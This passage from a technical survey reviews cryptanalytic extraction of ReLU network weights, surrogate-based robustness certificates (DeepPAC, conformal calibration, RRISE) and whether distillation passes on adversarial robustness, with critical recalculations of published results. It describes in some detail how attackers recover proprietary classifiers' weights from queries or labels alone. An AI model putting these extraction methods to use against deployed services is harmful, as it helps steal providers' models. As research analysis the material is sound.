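Finite precision makes a perfect copy unrealistic, so Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov define an approximate version. Two models f and g are *(ε, δ)-functionally equivalent* on a set of inputs S if

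P[|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ for x drawn at random from S.

The surrogate's outputs may differ from the target's by more than ε on at most a fraction δ of the inputs. For δ = 10⁻⁹ they measured ε on a billion random inputs, and for δ = 0 they bounded it mathematically. Each network in the table has one output, and layer sizes are listed from input to output.

| Layer sizes | Weights | Queries | ε for δ = 10⁻⁹ | ε for δ = 0 |
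|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 600,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 3.0 million | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 230,000 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 370,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |

No δ above zero, however small, supports a certificate for the target. In the unit cube that contains all CIFAR-10 images, a ball of radius 0.5 fills about 10⁻⁴³⁹⁰ of the volume. Two models could differ throughout the balls around all 10,000 test images and still satisfy the definition with δ = 10⁻⁹. Similarly, the checksum target and its clean counterpart N are (0, 2⁻⁶⁴)-functionally equivalent on 8-bit images, yet only the checksum target has an adversarial example next to every image.

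With δ = 0, every surrogate output is within ε of the target's, as the margin condition requires. If ε is 4 × 10⁻⁸ for each logit, the surrogate's certificate carries over to the target wherever the surrogate's margin stays above 8 × 10⁻⁸ throughout the ball, so hardly any certified radius is lost.

But Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov used the target's true weights to calculate ε for δ = 0. They matched each recovered neuron to the original and followed the weight errors through the layers or, for small networks, solved an optimisation problem exactly. Their printed formula for the layer-by-layer bound also omits terms. If a layer's input is exact, the formula counts errors in the layer's biases but not in its weights. The omission may be only a misprint, since every bound in the table exceeds the largest error in the random sample.

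A client who doesn't have the weights has to rely on the architecture. If the client knows how many neurons each layer has and the attack recovers all of them, no neurons are left that could implement a hidden exception. The client can then require a margin far larger than the errors seen on fresh queries, to allow for numerical error. The resulting certificate is reliable only if the provider described the architecture accurately.

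### Finding signs in polynomial time

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab et al., 2023) removed the search over all sign combinations. Its main technique, the neuron wiggle, starts at a critical point and moves the input slightly in a direction that affects the chosen neuron much more than the others. Moving one way activates the neuron and tends to change the output more than moving the other way, where the ReLU blocks the effect. Other neurons can obscure the difference, so the attack repeats the test at many critical points. About 200 points per neuron gave the right sign, except possibly in the last hidden layer, where the attack uses a separate method.

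The attack was tested on a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and 1.2 million weights. Finding all 2,048 signs took 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. The older method would have searched 2²⁵⁶ sign combinations per layer. The attack works with logits or softmax probabilities, and 64-bit arithmetic was precise enough.

However, the experiment recovered only the signs. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* notes that Canales-Martínez and colleagues did not evaluate the full extraction. When that paper combined their sign recovery with the earlier weight recovery, on networks with at most 100 hidden neurons in two layers, recovering the weights took most of the time.

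In *Navigating the Deep*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2026) improved the weight recovery and claim the first complete attack that runs in polynomial time. They report recovering at least eight layers of networks trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10, whereas earlier attacks could barely recover three at similar widths. They name floating-point error as the main remaining limit on the complete attack.

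### Recovery from labels alone

An attacker who sees only labels cannot measure slopes but can trace the decision boundary. In a ReLU network, the boundary is made of flat pieces and usually bends where a neuron switches on or off. For example, if the label depends on the sign of x₂ − max(0, x₁), the boundary is horizontal for negative x₁ and rises at 45 degrees for positive x₁. The bend at (0, 0) is a critical point of the hidden neuron. In a plane, two bends caused by the same neuron determine its critical line, and so its weights up to scale.

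*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) presents the first attack of this kind and reports extracting networks with 100,000 parameters in several hours on one processor core. Most of those parameters connect the inputs to very few neurons. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) reports that the attack handled at most four hidden neurons, distinguished only two classes and took exponential time to find the signs.

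Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues developed a polynomial-time method for recovering a network's weights and tested it on a CIFAR-10 network with 832 hidden neurons in four layers and 935,370 parameters. To find a neuron's sign, they start at a bend in the decision boundary, follow the boundary in both directions, and measure the distance to the point where a neuron in a later layer switches. This distance is usually shorter on the side where the neuron being tested is active. If 55% of tests indicate the right sign, about 1,000 tests give 99% confidence.

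Recovering the weights took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine with a GPU, and recovering the signs took another 8.5. These times do not cover a complete attack through an interface, because the experiment assumed that all earlier layers had already been recovered perfectly, calculated the boundary's direction from the network itself instead of by querying labels, and skipped the step that groups bends by neuron. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues estimate that a straightforward version of that step alone would take weeks.

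*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) disputes the claim that hard-label extraction takes polynomial time in general. A neuron that is almost always active causes almost no bends, and observing a bend becomes exponentially harder with depth. Canales-Martínez and colleagues had argued that the next layer can absorb such a neuron as a nearly linear function, with very little error. The 2025 paper finds that ignoring even one causes a non-negligible error in the hard-label attack. Even if inputs that switch the neuron off are rare, they matter for a certificate, because the copy is wrong there and they could lie inside the certified ball.

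*Normal Alignment* (2026) reports more accurate votes on the signs than the boundary-walking method gives, in experiments that shrink CIFAR-10 images to 192 input values and MNIST images to 64.

### Networks that resist recovery

No method can recover every network efficiently, as Jagielski and colleagues' networks that output zero almost everywhere show. The building block of those networks is a "bump" made from three ReLU neurons:

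max(0, x − a) + max(0, x − b) − 2·max(0, x − (a + b)/2).

A network can compute a bump, a function of one input that is zero except between two values a and b. If it computes one bump for each of k inputs and feeds them all into a neuron that stays off unless every bump is active, its output is nonzero only inside a tiny box. Each query that returns zero rules out at most one of the non-overlapping places where that box could be.

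Their proof that checking functional equivalence is NP-hard uses the same bump. Suppose each input is 0 or 1, and the bump is centred where 3x₁ + 5x₂ + 9x₃ equals 12. The network differs from the zero function only if some of the numbers 3, 5 and 9 add up to 12, as 3 and 9 do. For a long list of large numbers, deciding whether such a subset exists is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard, so checking functional equivalence is too.

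Jagielski and colleagues also cite a result that limits distillation in particular. For deep networks with random weights, learning methods that use only noisy averages over the data, such as gradient descent, need a number of samples exponential in the depth. Weight recovery compares individual outputs, so it avoids this limit. It still fails on the box networks because almost no query would find their critical points.

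Trained networks are not built this way, and Canales-Martínez and colleagues expect their attack to work on them. But they also found neurons in trained networks that were never active. These neurons are probably harmless, but a client cannot use queries to tell them apart from the neurons of a hidden backdoor.

### The distance from deployed classifiers

The networks in these experiments are much less accurate than the classifiers that companies would sell. The four-layer network in the hard-label experiment reached 52% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while DUCD's ResNet-34 target reached 93.15%. A ResNet-18 in its usual CIFAR-10 form has about 11 million weights. It has about 557,000 ReLU units, while Canales-Martínez and colleagues' network has 2,048. The ResNet-18's first layer produces 65,536 values from 3,072 inputs, so the simpler sign methods, which are for networks whose layers get narrower,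 do not apply.

ResNets also contain skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the next few layers, and Canales-Martínez and colleagues assume there are none. They say that convolutions alone are not an obstacle, because a convolution is a special case of a fully connected layer. Smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid have no critical points for their attack to find. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) extends weight recovery to PReLU, which has a sloped line in place of ReLU's flat side. Its attack can use either raw outputs or only the highest few probabilities. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) attacks a component of Transformers, but only in isolation.

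Limited precision is another obstacle. In 16-bit floating point, neighbouring numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0078 apart, so with a step of 0.001, rounding logits in this range can change the estimated slope by up to 7.8. In 64-bit arithmetic, the error is about 2 × 10⁻¹². *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) describes the existing query attacks as inapplicable to its own 16-bit convolutional models. Rounding probabilities to a few decimals causes the same problem. An interface that accepts only 8-bit images does too, because the smallest possible step is then 1/255.

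Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov say that adding noise to the computation or returning only labels easily breaks their attack. The later hard-label attacks show that hiding the scores is not a complete defence in principle, although they still need finely adjusted inputs. Most of the attacks also require the attacker to know the architecture in advance. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) address this requirement. Dropping the requirement makes extraction more realistic, but a client who wants a certificate would still need other assurance that no neurons are missing.

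## Correcting a certificate for the surrogate's measured error

A surrogate that only approximates the target can still support a weaker certificate. The user compares the two models on random inputs, computes a statistical bound on how far apart they usually are, and reduces the surrogate's certificate by that amount. The resulting guarantee has exceptions, and how useful it is depends on where the random inputs came from. Some methods sample points from the ball around a single image, and others sample whole images.

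### A linear surrogate for a single ball

Li, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning*, present DeepPAC, which builds a new surrogate for every image it examines. (They are a different group from the one behind DUCD.) Suppose the target T gives an image the label c. For each rival class i, let Δᵢ(x) = Tᵢ(x) − T_c(x) be the rival's score minus the score of c. T returns c wherever every Δᵢ is negative. DeepPAC works in three steps:

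1. Draw K points uniformly at random from the ℓ∞ ball of radius r around the image, and query the target for its scores at each one.
2. For each rival, fit an affine function of the pixel values to Δᵢ. Choose the coefficients that make λ, the largest error at any sampled point, as small as possible.
3. Find the highest value of each affine function in the ball, which is always at a corner. Raise every pixel value with a positive coefficient by r and lower the others by r. If the highest value plus λ is negative for every rival, declare the target robust.

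The second step is an example of scenario optimisation, a technique from control engineering. It takes a constraint that should hold at infinitely many points and enforces it at K random ones. If the problem has v adjustable numbers and

K ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/η) + v),

then, with confidence at least 1 − η, the solution breaks the constraint on at most a share ε of the ball. In DeepPAC, this means that the affine functions are within λ of the true score differences on all but a share ε of the ball.

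Li, Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that has two inputs and two classes. The fit has four adjustable numbers (a constant, two coefficients and λ), so with ε = 0.01 and η = 0.001, K must be at least 200 × (6.91 + 4), or 2,182. The fitted function is −22.41 + 2.80x₁ − 9.10x₂, with λ = 9.82, and both inputs range from −1 to 1. Its highest value is −10.51, at (1, −1). Adding λ gives −0.69, which is below zero, so the network passes DeepPAC's robustness check, but only narrowly.

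The formula requires far more points for real images because v grows with the number of pixel values and classes. With CIFAR-10's 3,072 pixel values and nine rival classes, v is 27,658 and K is about 5.5 million. DeepPAC avoids this by first estimating the coefficients from a few thousand points, then refitting only the largest coefficients, and finally measuring the error λ on fresh points. In that last step λ is the only adjustable number, so 1,582 fresh points are enough for any image size.

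The measurement step doesn't depend on how the surrogate was made, so a model distilled from the target could replace the affine functions, as long as a verifier can bound its score differences throughout the ball. The resulting condition is the margin condition for the target claim, except that it uses an error measured on samples instead of an error bound that holds everywhere.

### How the estimates compare with attacks and proofs

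Li, Sun and colleagues compared the largest radius DeepPAC accepted with the radii from three other methods on 12 MNIST networks. ERAN, a verification tool, gave a proven lower limit on the true robust radius, and the attack PGD gave an upper limit by finding adversarial examples. DeepPAC's radius mostly fell between the two. PROVERO, which samples points in the ball and tests statistically how often the label changes, usually accepted radii above 100/255, well above those at which PGD had found adversarial examples.

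DeepPAC also runs on networks that are too large for ERAN. For two ResNet-50 networks trained to resist attacks, it used 121,600 queries per image at a radius of 4/255. It accepted 30 and 29 of 50 images when the task had ten ImageNet classes, but only 10 and 6 of 50 with all 1,000 classes. In the larger task, it fitted a single affine function for the highest-scoring rival class, which saves time but makes the approximation harder.

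They also tested a commercial image-recognition service from Baidu on a picture of a dandelion. After 49,600 queries, DeepPAC could not confirm that the service was robust within a radius of 5/255. The corner of that region where DeepPAC's affine function was highest was an adversarial example, which the service labelled "sky".

### Why an adversarial example can hide in a tiny share of the ball

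Even without a planted backdoor, a fraction ε of the ball is more than large enough to contain an adversarial example, because random points almost never resemble the changes an attacker would make.

Let u be the average change in an image's pixel values divided by r, so that u is 1 when every value rises by r and −1 when every value falls by r. At a random point in the ball around a CIFAR-10 image, the rises and falls nearly cancel, and u has a standard deviation of 1/96. At the corner where every value rises by r, u is therefore 96 standard deviations above its mean.

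Suppose the score difference for the only rival is −1 + 2u. It stays close to −1 at random points, so a method that only counts labels would classify the target as robust, even though the difference reaches +1 at the corner and the label changes there. DeepPAC would estimate the slope from the small variations in the scores and correctly withhold the certificate. This use of the scores probably explains much of its advantage over PROVERO.

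Suppose the score difference is −1 + 4·max(0, u − ½), which a network can compute with a single ReLU neuron. The chance that a random point has u above ½ is less than 10⁻¹⁶⁶, so every query would return −1. DeepPAC would then fit the constant −1 with λ = 0 and declare the target robust, yet raising every pixel value by r makes the score difference +1. Reducing ε would not help, because even if DeepPAC used 20 million queries to measure λ, ε could not go much below one in a million.

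Concentration may also explain why DeepPAC's results on three CIFAR-10 ResNets barely depended on ε. When Li, Sun and colleagues raised ε from 0.01 to 0.1, the estimated radii changed by at most 1/255. They take this as evidence that the affine model fits well. But if errors at random points are all about the same size, ignoring the worst 10% of them reduces λ only slightly more than ignoring the worst 1%. In that case, we could infer little about errors in the corners from the small change in radii.

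The surrogate isn't needed for the formal guarantee either. If the target returns c at 688 random points in the ball, then with 99.9% confidence it returns c on at least 99% of the ball. The affine surrogate adds an extrapolation to the corners. The comparison with ERAN and PGD suggests that this extrapolation is often good, but no theorem covers it.

### Conformal calibration

With conformal calibration, a user can measure the surrogate's error once on a set of images and use the result to bound the error on new ones, instead of measuring it around each image. Suppose the user measures the error on 99 calibration images, and a new image comes from the same distribution. If there are no ties, the new image's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 errors, so with 95% probability it is no larger than the 95th smallest calibration error. In general, for m calibration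 errors and an allowed failure rate γ, the bound is the ⌈(m + 1)(1 − γ)⌉-th smallest calibration error.

This holds for any surrogate and any distribution of errors. It requires only that the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Images drawn independently from one distribution are exchangeable.

### Predicting the result of smoothing

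*RRISE* applies conformal calibration to randomized smoothing. Its surrogate, unlike those described so far, takes a clean image and predicts in one pass what share of noisy copies the base classifier would assign to each class.

To train it, *RRISE* runs the base classifier on up to 10,000 noisy copies of every training image and records the share of each label. The surrogate learns to match these shares through cross-entropy. On each calibration image, the method then compares the surrogate's top probability q with a lower confidence bound, obtained by sampling, on the true share of the surrogate's chosen class. The calibrated offset δ is the conformal bound on how much q exceeds this lower bound. For a new image, the certified radius is

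R = σ · Φ⁻¹(q − δ).

If the lower bounds from sampling fail with probability at most β, then q − δ is at most the smoothed classifier's true top probability, with probability at least 1 − β − γ. If this bound holds and q − δ exceeds 1/2, the surrogate's label must match the smoothed classifier's, because no other class can have a majority. Users can therefore check from the surrogate's output alone whether the guarantee of agreement applies.

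*RRISE* reports certified accuracy at radius 0, for which any positive radius is enough. The gap between the surrogate and direct sampling with 10,000 copies was at most 0.84 percentage points:

| Dataset | Direct sampling (%) | Surrogate (%) | Images needed to recover the training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 87.63 | 87.44 | 60,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.88 | 70.26 | 50,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.75 | 33.91 | 50,000 |
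| Tiny ImageNet | 27.98 | 27.43 | 100,000 |

One pass through the surrogate replaces 10,000 evaluations of the base classifier. Compared with methods that stop sampling early on easy images, the surrogate must process more images before it saves enough computation to make up for its training, from about 165,000 to 425,000. If the target is a black box, labelling 10,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 training image would take 500 million queries, 25 times DUCD's budget. Surrogates trained with 500 copies per image produced similar radii near the certification threshold, and using 500 would reduce the total to 25 million queries.

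### The cost of a lower failure rate

All the figures in that table are for an allowed total failure rate, β + γ, of 25%, whereas Cohen and colleagues allowed 0.1% in their smoothing experiments. With direct sampling, lowering the failure rate from 25% to 0.1% reduces the radius by only about 3% if 9,500 of 10,000 noisy copies receive the top label.

The surrogate loses much more certified radius because its offset has to cover rare, large errors. The next table uses the offsets that *RRISE* measured on CIFAR-10, with σ = 0.25. The third column shows the radius for an image with q = 0.95, and the last shows the radius if q were 1.

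| Total failure rate | Offset δ | Radius at q = 0.95 | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 5% | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 1% | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The paper's certified accuracies don't reflect this. It reports 70.26% for CIFAR-10 at all four failure rates. On CIFAR-100 it reports 33.91% even when the offset is 0.57 or 0.76. At those offsets no image can have q − δ above 1/2, so certified accuracy must be zero by the paper's definition.

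Other figures in the paper allow a correction for some settings. It gives the share of test images with q − δ between 0.5 and 0.75, and the accuracy on those images. When the offset is above 0.25, q − δ can't reach 0.75, so this group contains every certified image. Multiplying the two figures then gives the approximate certified accuracy:

| Dataset | Total failure rate | Offset δ | Reported certified accuracy (%) | Recalculated (%) |
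|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 1% | 0.28 | 87.44 | 84.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.40 | 70.26 | 54.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 0.44 | 33.91 | 23.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5% | 0.57 | 33.91 | 0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 5% | 0.45 | 27.43 | 19.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1% | 0.66 | 27.43 | 0 |

The 0.84-point result probably has the same problem. At a failure rate of 25%, the offsets are 0.02 or less on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, so the reported accuracies there should be nearly right. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet the offsets are 0.16 and 0.10, so the true gap from direct sampling is probably larger than reported.

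Calibration also affects the comparison with an earlier surrogate method by Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta. *RRISE* reports certified accuracy 1.23 to 1.91 times as high as that method's on Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-100. But the earlier method's offsets on those datasets were 0.65 and 0.98, so it certified nothing after calibration.

### Starting without the target's weights

*RRISE* also relies on the base classifier's architecture and weights, which a black-box target doesn't provide. Its surrogate starts as a copy of the base classifier, and the main experiments train only the classification head. Because the base classifier was already trained on noisy images, the surrogate inherits features that respond little to noise.

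An ablation compares this with a surrogate that starts from random weights. These are the resulting offsets at a total failure rate of 25%:

| Dataset | Target's weights, only the head trained | Target's weights, all layers trained | Random weights, all layers trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.57 |

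On the two harder datasets, the surrogate with random initial weights can't certify any image, even with a 25% failure rate. On CIFAR-10, its largest possible radius is 0.22, compared with 0.51 for a surrogate that starts from the target's weights.

Someone with only query access might do better than the surrogates in the ablation. Each was trained on a fixed set of clean images without random crops or flips, which encourages overfitting. More varied images could help, although each new one needs its own noisy copies. Starting from a public pre-trained network instead of random weights might also help.

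Another option is to keep an ordinary distilled surrogate A and calibrate an offset for the difference between A and T under noise. For each of 1,000 calibration images, the user would estimate A's top-label share by sampling, find a lower bound on T's share of the same label from 1,000 queries, and record the gap. With γ = 5%, the offset would be the 951st smallest gap. For a new image, the user would sample A, subtract the offset and convert the result to a radius, without querying T. Calibration would take a million queries in total, whereas bounding the noise disagreement separately for each image takes new queries for every image. The offset might be large, because it has to cover images on which the models differ unusually often.

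### How many certificates could fail

A 5% failure rate in conformal calibration is an average over all images from the calibration distribution. Users care about the failure rate among the images that receive a certificate, which can be higher.

Suppose the total failure rate is 5% and 40% of images receive a certificate. Out of 1,000 images, the method may overestimate the smoothed target's top probability for 50. If all 50 are among the 400 certified images, 12.5% of the certificates are wrong. On Tiny ImageNet at a 5% failure rate, *RRISE* certified 43.2% of test images, so up to 11.6% of the certificates could be wrong. On CIFAR-100 at a 10% failure rate, it certified 42.8%, so up to 23% could be wrong.

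These are upper limits, but there is some reason to expect failures to concentrate among certified images. The method certifies an image when q is high, and q is more likely to be high when the surrogate has overestimated the true probability. An image with q below δ can't fail, since q − δ is negative, and it can't be certified either. Failures can also concentrate in one class of images. For example, the guarantee would allow nearly all the failures to fall on cats if cats were rare enough in the data.

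*RRISE* checks for inflated radii by comparing its average radius near the certification threshold with the average from direct sampling. The averages match to two decimals, but overestimates on some images could cancel underestimates on others, and the images near the threshold aren't exactly the same for both methods.

The user can check the certificates directly by collecting fresh images that the surrogate certifies, sampling the smoothed target on each one, and counting how often the claimed probability is too high. If none of 400 certificates fails, the failure rate among certified images is below 1.7% with 99.9% confidence. This check takes as much work as certifying 400 images directly, but the result applies to every later image from the same distribution.

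A failed certificate states a larger radius than the smoothing theorem supports. This doesn't prove that an adversarial example exists within the stated radius, because the theorem assumes the worst-case classifier with the same top probability.

### Inputs chosen by an attacker

*RRISE* notes that its guarantee may fail when the input distribution changes, and suggests monitoring and recalibration. Attackers are harder to handle because they can search for images on which the surrogate is wrong, and such images aren't exchangeable with the calibration set.

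Suppose the smoothed target labels every image within 0.3 of a clean picture x "cat", and the surrogate correctly certifies this. An attacker then moves the picture by 0.2 to x′, which the smoothed target still labels "cat". But in *RRISE*'s intended use, the user receives the surrogate's label for x′, computed in one noise-free pass through an ordinary network. The surrogate might label x′ "dog" with q = 0.99 and attach a large radius. The certificate at x still holds for the smoothed target, but it doesn't protect someone who receives the surrogate's labels.

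Direct sampling does not have this weakness. Its failure probability comes from the random noise that the user draws, so its guarantee holds for any fixed image, no matter who chose it. The same is true of the per-image bound on noise disagreement.

The system could answer with the smoothed target's votes and use the surrogate only to estimate radii for clean images. A certificate at x would then cover the answers users receive for altered versions of x. Predicting a label takes fewer noisy copies than certifying a radius, so this would still save computation, although much less than a single pass does.

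### Bounding the outputs of a segmentation network

Conformal bounds can also correct a surrogate's *reachable set*, the set of all outputs it can produce from a given set of inputs. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) applies this to segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image. One target network outputs 8.3 million logits for each street scene, far too many for existing deterministic verifiers.

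Their earlier method trained a small ReLU network, the surrogate, to imitate the target on altered versions of one image. A verifier computed a set containing all the surrogate's possible outputs. Conformal calibration then gave a range for the difference between the two networks' logits, and the method enlarged the set by that range. If the surrogate's logit for "road" at some pixel lies between 4 and 6, and the calibrated error is at most 1, the target's logit lies between 3 and 7, apart from the allowed exceptions. The pixel counts as robust if the lower limit for its original label exceeds the upper limit for every other label.

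This method resembles DeepPAC but uses a more flexible surrogate, and it has similar problems with size. Hashemi and colleagues say that a surrogate that imitates the classifier poorly gives loose bounds, that training becomes infeasible when many pixels can change, and that the verifier runs out of memory.

Their new surrogate needs no training. They run the target on thousands of randomly altered images, compress the outputs to fewer dimensions to keep the computation manageable, and form the convex hull of the results, which is the smallest convex set that contains them. The surrogate is the target followed by a "clipping block", which moves any output outside the hull to a nearest point in it, so the surrogate's reachable set lies within the hull. Conformal calibration then bounds how far the target's real outputs are from the clipped ones.

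This works with a black-box target that returns logits, but the surrogate contains the target, so it can't replace it. Every evaluation of the surrogate also queries the target. In the main experiments, calibration used 8,000 altered images and the hull used up to 4,000, so each certificate took up to about 12,000 queries.

Hashemi and colleagues bound the chance that an unlucky calibration set leaves a user with a higher failure rate than the stated one. An ordinary conformal guarantee averages over possible calibration sets, so it could understate the failure rate for a particular set. Using the second-largest of 8,000 calibration errors as the error bound, they have 99.7% confidence that the enlarged set contains at least 99.9% of the target's outputs. This guarantee covers all the pixels together, so the failure rate doesn't grow with image size. Average running times for the three targets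 were between 5.6 and 18.3 minutes.

The 99.9% still refers to random alterations from a distribution that the tester chooses, and the change of surrogate makes this limitation more serious. The small ReLU network's reachable set covered every permitted input, including the corners, so the method at least extrapolated to worst-case changes, as DeepPAC does. But the convex hull contains only combinations of outputs from the random sample. If an attacker's change leads to an output far outside the hull, the sample may not reveal it.

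Hashemi and colleagues judge how loose their bounds are by comparing them with the range of outputs from a million random alterations. A close match shows that the bounds are tight for random changes. For a user worried about attacks, a better test would be to run a strong attack on the pixels that the method marks as robust and count how many labels change.

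## Whether distillation passes on robustness

A certificate for the surrogate is only worth carrying over if the surrogate is robust, and ordinary classifiers usually aren't. Distilling a robust target might make the surrogate robust too. Most tests of this use targets made robust by adversarial training, which attacks the network at every step and trains it to label the attacked images correctly. A variant called TRADES also penalises differences between the network's probabilities for an image and for its attacked version.

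Projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual attack in these tests, repeatedly moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the classifier's loss, while keeping the total change within a fixed ℓ∞ radius. AutoAttack combines several attacks and is harder to withstand.

### Matching the teacher's gradients

Shao and colleagues distilled robust teachers into smaller students in two ways. Their ordinary distillation weighted the true label and the teacher's probabilities equally. Their own method also penalizes differences between the teacher's and student's input gradients. For each training image, it computes the gradient of each model's cross-entropy loss with respect to the pixels and adds the ℓ₂ norm of the difference to the student's loss.

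On CIFAR-10 the teacher was a WideResNet trained with TRADES and the student a MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones. The attack was 20-step PGD with radius 8/255. On ImageNet the teacher was an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and the student a ResNet-18, and the attack was 40-step PGD with radius 0.003 on 1,000 images. Accuracies are in per cent:

| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
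|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Teacher | 84.92 | 56.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | Student's architecture, no teacher | 91.82 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | Student, ordinary distillation | 92.56 | 5.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | Student, gradients matched | 93.03 | 17.81 |
| ImageNet | Teacher | 63.1 | 59.4 |
| ImageNet | Student's architecture, no teacher | 68.7 | 2.0 |
| ImageNet | Student, ordinary distillation | 66.3 | 1.5 |
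| ImageNet | Student, gradients matched | 54.2 | 37.5 |

Ordinary distillation passed on almost no robustness. Matching gradients helped on both datasets, but it lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet by 12 points. The ImageNet radius is also very small, at less than 1/255. At a radius of 0.01, the gradient-matched student's robust accuracy was 9.2%, compared with 49.0% for its teacher.

### The perfect-student proposition

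Shao and colleagues also prove that a gradient-matched student is at least as robust as its teacher if two assumptions hold. The student's loss must be zero on every training image, and both networks must be linear throughout the ball around the image in which the teacher's label is constant. Zero loss is supposed to make the two models' logits and gradients equal at the image. Two linear functions with the same value and gradient at one point are the same everywhere, so the student's label would also be constant throughout the ball.

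The zero-loss assumption cannot hold. The loss includes cross-entropy on the true label, which is zero only if the student gives that label a probability of exactly 1, and finite logits never do. The limiting case does not help either. If P is the vector of class probabilities and y is the true label, the gradient of the cross-entropy is

Σₖ (Pₖ − 1[k = y]) ∇aₖ,

where 1[k = y] is 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise, and ∇aₖ is the gradient of the logit for class k. As the probability of y approaches 1, every weight in this sum approaches zero, so the two models' loss gradients match however different their logit gradients are. The proof needs weights that are not all zero, which contradicts its own assumption.

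Dropping the cross-entropy term removes this contradiction, but with three or more classes, a student can still match the teacher's weighted sum of logit gradients without matching each gradient. Suppose the teacher's logits are (2.08, 0, 0) at every input, which gives probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and a label that never changes. A student has the same logits at x, but as the input moves in some direction, its logit for class 2 rises with slope 10 and its logit for class 3 falls with slope 10. If class 1 is the true label, the weights in the sum are −0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the student's loss gradient is 0.1 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 0, the same as the teacher's. Both networks are linear and match on everything the loss measures at x, but the student's label changes once the input moves 0.21 in that direction.

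Matching the gradient of every logit separately would repair the proposition, and a surrogate's certificate would then also hold for the target. But to rely on that certificate, a client would need to know that the target is linear throughout the ball, which queries cannot establish for the same reason they cannot establish a Lipschitz bound. If the client did know this, the target's own logits and gradients at x would give its exact robust radius, and the surrogate would be unnecessary. Queries also don't return the target's gradients, and estimating them takes 3,073 queries for each CIFAR-10 image.

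### A bound without assumptions

A second result from Shao and colleagues requires neither assumption. Write each model's loss at a nearby point x + ε as its loss at x, plus the change that its gradient at x predicts, plus a remainder. Let γ_S and γ_T be the largest remainders, in absolute value, for the student and teacher within radius δ. Subtracting one expansion from the other shows that the two models' losses at x + ε differ by at most

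γ_S + γ_T + L_S(x) + L_T(x) + δ‖∇L_S(x) − ∇L_T(x)‖,

where L_S and L_T are the losses. For an ℓ∞ ball, the norm in the last term has to be the ℓ₁ norm. Gradient matching reduces this last term, and training that makes the student more nearly linear reduces γ_S.

Shao and colleagues estimated these quantities on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. At radius 8/255, γ_S was 21.7 for a student trained without a teacher, 10.3 with ordinary distillation and 4.9 with matched gradients. The ranking matches the students' measured robustness, so the quantities are useful for comparing training methods.

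The bound is too loose to guarantee a correct label. With ten classes, a correctly labelled image has a cross-entropy loss of at most ln 10 ≈ 2.3. A difference of 4.9 would therefore allow the student to mislabel an attacked image even if the teacher classified it correctly with complete confidence.

### When natural images are enough

Ordinary distillation does better without the true labels. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, trained MobileNetV2 students to match teachers' probabilities on natural images, without attacking anything during distillation. They then attacked the students with 20-step PGD at a radius of 8/255. All figures are in per cent:

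| Dataset | Teacher | Teacher, clean | Teacher, robust | Student, clean | Student, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, ordinary training | 94.75 | 0.0 | 93.53 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, adversarial training | 76.54 | 44.46 | 76.86 | 38.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet, TRADES | 84.92 | 56.61 | 85.6 | 21.69 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet, adversarial training | 84.41 | 45.75 | 92.49 | 5.46 |
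| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet, adversarial training | 59.9 | 28.36 | 25.54 | 1.30 |

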